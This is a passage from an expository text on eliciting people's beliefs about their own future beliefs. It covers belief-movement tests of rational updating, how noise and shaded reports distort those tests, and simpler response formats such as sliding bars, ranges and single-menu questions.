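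Moore and Healy could not check this for individuals because they did not observe how a quiz had felt to the person taking it. Asking for second-order beliefs would not reveal that feeling either, but Chambers and Lambert suggest comparisons it would make possible. The elicitor could see where each person's later belief fell in the distribution that person had announced beforehand. The elicitor could also test whether people expect to recognise their successes more readily than their failures, or to learn more about their own performance than about other people's.

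### When beliefs move too much

A person's reports can show that something is wrong even if the elicitor never sees his signals. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. For a yes-or-no outcome, movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). If a person updates correctly, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

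The reason is the law of iterated expectations. If a belief moves from p to P, and P averages p, then the expected squared change is

E[(P − p)²] = E[P²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[P(1 − P)].

For a single change, this is the earlier result that the expected gain from learning under the quadratic score equals the variance of the posteriors. Summing over several changes gives the general result.

Someone who starts at 0.5 and updates correctly can expect a total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes in his probability, of at most 0.25, however many signals he receives. Suppose his probability goes from 0.5 to 0.9, back to 0.5 and then to 0.9 again. It has moved by 0.48, while his uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p) for a probability p, has fallen by only 0.16. This could happen to a rational person who received misleading evidence, so one such history proves little. If the same excess appears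 on average over many histories, the beliefs are not consistent with correct updating.

However, the test uses reported beliefs, so errors in reporting can look like errors in updating. Suppose a person updates perfectly, but each number he reports is off by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. These errors add 0.005 to the expected movement for each change between reports, but they don't affect the expected fall in uncertainty. After twenty changes, they have added 0.1, which is large compared with the limit of 0.25.

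If a person instead shades his reports towards the centre, always reporting halfway between his belief and 0.5, both the movement and the fall in uncertainty shrink to a quarter of their true size. He therefore passes the test even though his reports hide most of what he learned. The elicitor can detect the shading by counting the outcome as a final belief of 0 or 1. If someone moves from 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9 but reports 0.3 or 0.7, the expected movement, including the final step to the outcome, is 0.17 when it should be 0.25.

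People also make real errors in updating. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. People who don't foresee this will expect weak evidence to move them less than it does and strong evidence to move them more, so their second-order beliefs will be wrong even when they report them honestly.

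How firmly people hold a prior can also affect their updating. In an experiment by Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024), participants saw a grid whose mix of black and white squares represented the prior. Those who saw it for longer gave more weight to the prior and less to later signals, although in theory this kind of confidence should not affect their average posterior. Two people who state the same prior may therefore react differently to the same evidence, so an elicitor who knows only someone's prior and the quality of the signal cannot work out how much that person expects to learn.

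Some reports are too close to the centre for reasons other than incentives. In *Cognitive uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber describe how people treat different probabilities as somewhat alike, which compresses their stated probabilities towards an intermediate value. The urn experiment could separate the effect of incentives only because the participants had just read the correct prior. An elicitor who asks about a private signal has no correct answer to compare the report with.

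### Easier ways to answer

Few people could write down a distribution over their own future beliefs, but they could report one by moving bars on a screen. Moore and Healy's participants forecast scores this way, using eleven bars, one for each score. When a participant moved one bar, the computer adjusted the others so that the probabilities still added up to 100%. It also set the bars to random positions before each forecast, so that no single starting point influenced all the answers. People could use the same screen to report how likely they are to finish the test believing that their chance of passing is near 0%, 10%, 20% and so on.

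A few ranges may be enough. Manski and Neri used ranges to ask players about one another's beliefs. Suppose the elicitor divides the scale into four equal ranges and treats all the probability in each range as if it were at the midpoint. Agent C puts half his probability in the lowest range and half in the highest. The elicitor then values his menus as if he expected 0.125 or 0.875, which costs him about 5 cents on a $100 scale compared with an exact report.

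He could recover about 4 of those 5 cents by moving 15% from each end into the adjacent middle range, because this matches his true menu values better. Honest answers about the ranges are therefore no longer strictly his best reports, though few people would find this improvement or bother to make it. Chambers and Lambert note that when the response format is limited, the elicitor may be able to restore exact incentives by drawing from a coarser set of offers.

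Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision so that mistakes cost more. For example, a researcher who only needs to know whether a belief is above 30% would ask just that. An elicitor who wants to know how much an agent will learn could ask for the value of a single menu, as in Pęski and Stewart's question to the student about a guaranteed grade. Suppose she knows that Agent C starts at 0.5, and she offers him a later choice between a sure 0.5 and a ticket that pays 1 if he passes. The choice must be worth between 0.5 and 0.75 to him, so she can draw A from that range alone. If he claims he will learn nothing, he now loses 0.045 on average, or $4.50 on $100, which is twenty times as much as under the full protocol.

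The elicitor gives up detail in return. The choice is worth 0.65 to both Agent C and Agent D, even though Agent D might learn his result for certain. That difference may not matter for the ski trip, because the skier needs to know whether waiting until Wednesday is worth more than booking today, and she can learn that from a single well-chosen menu.
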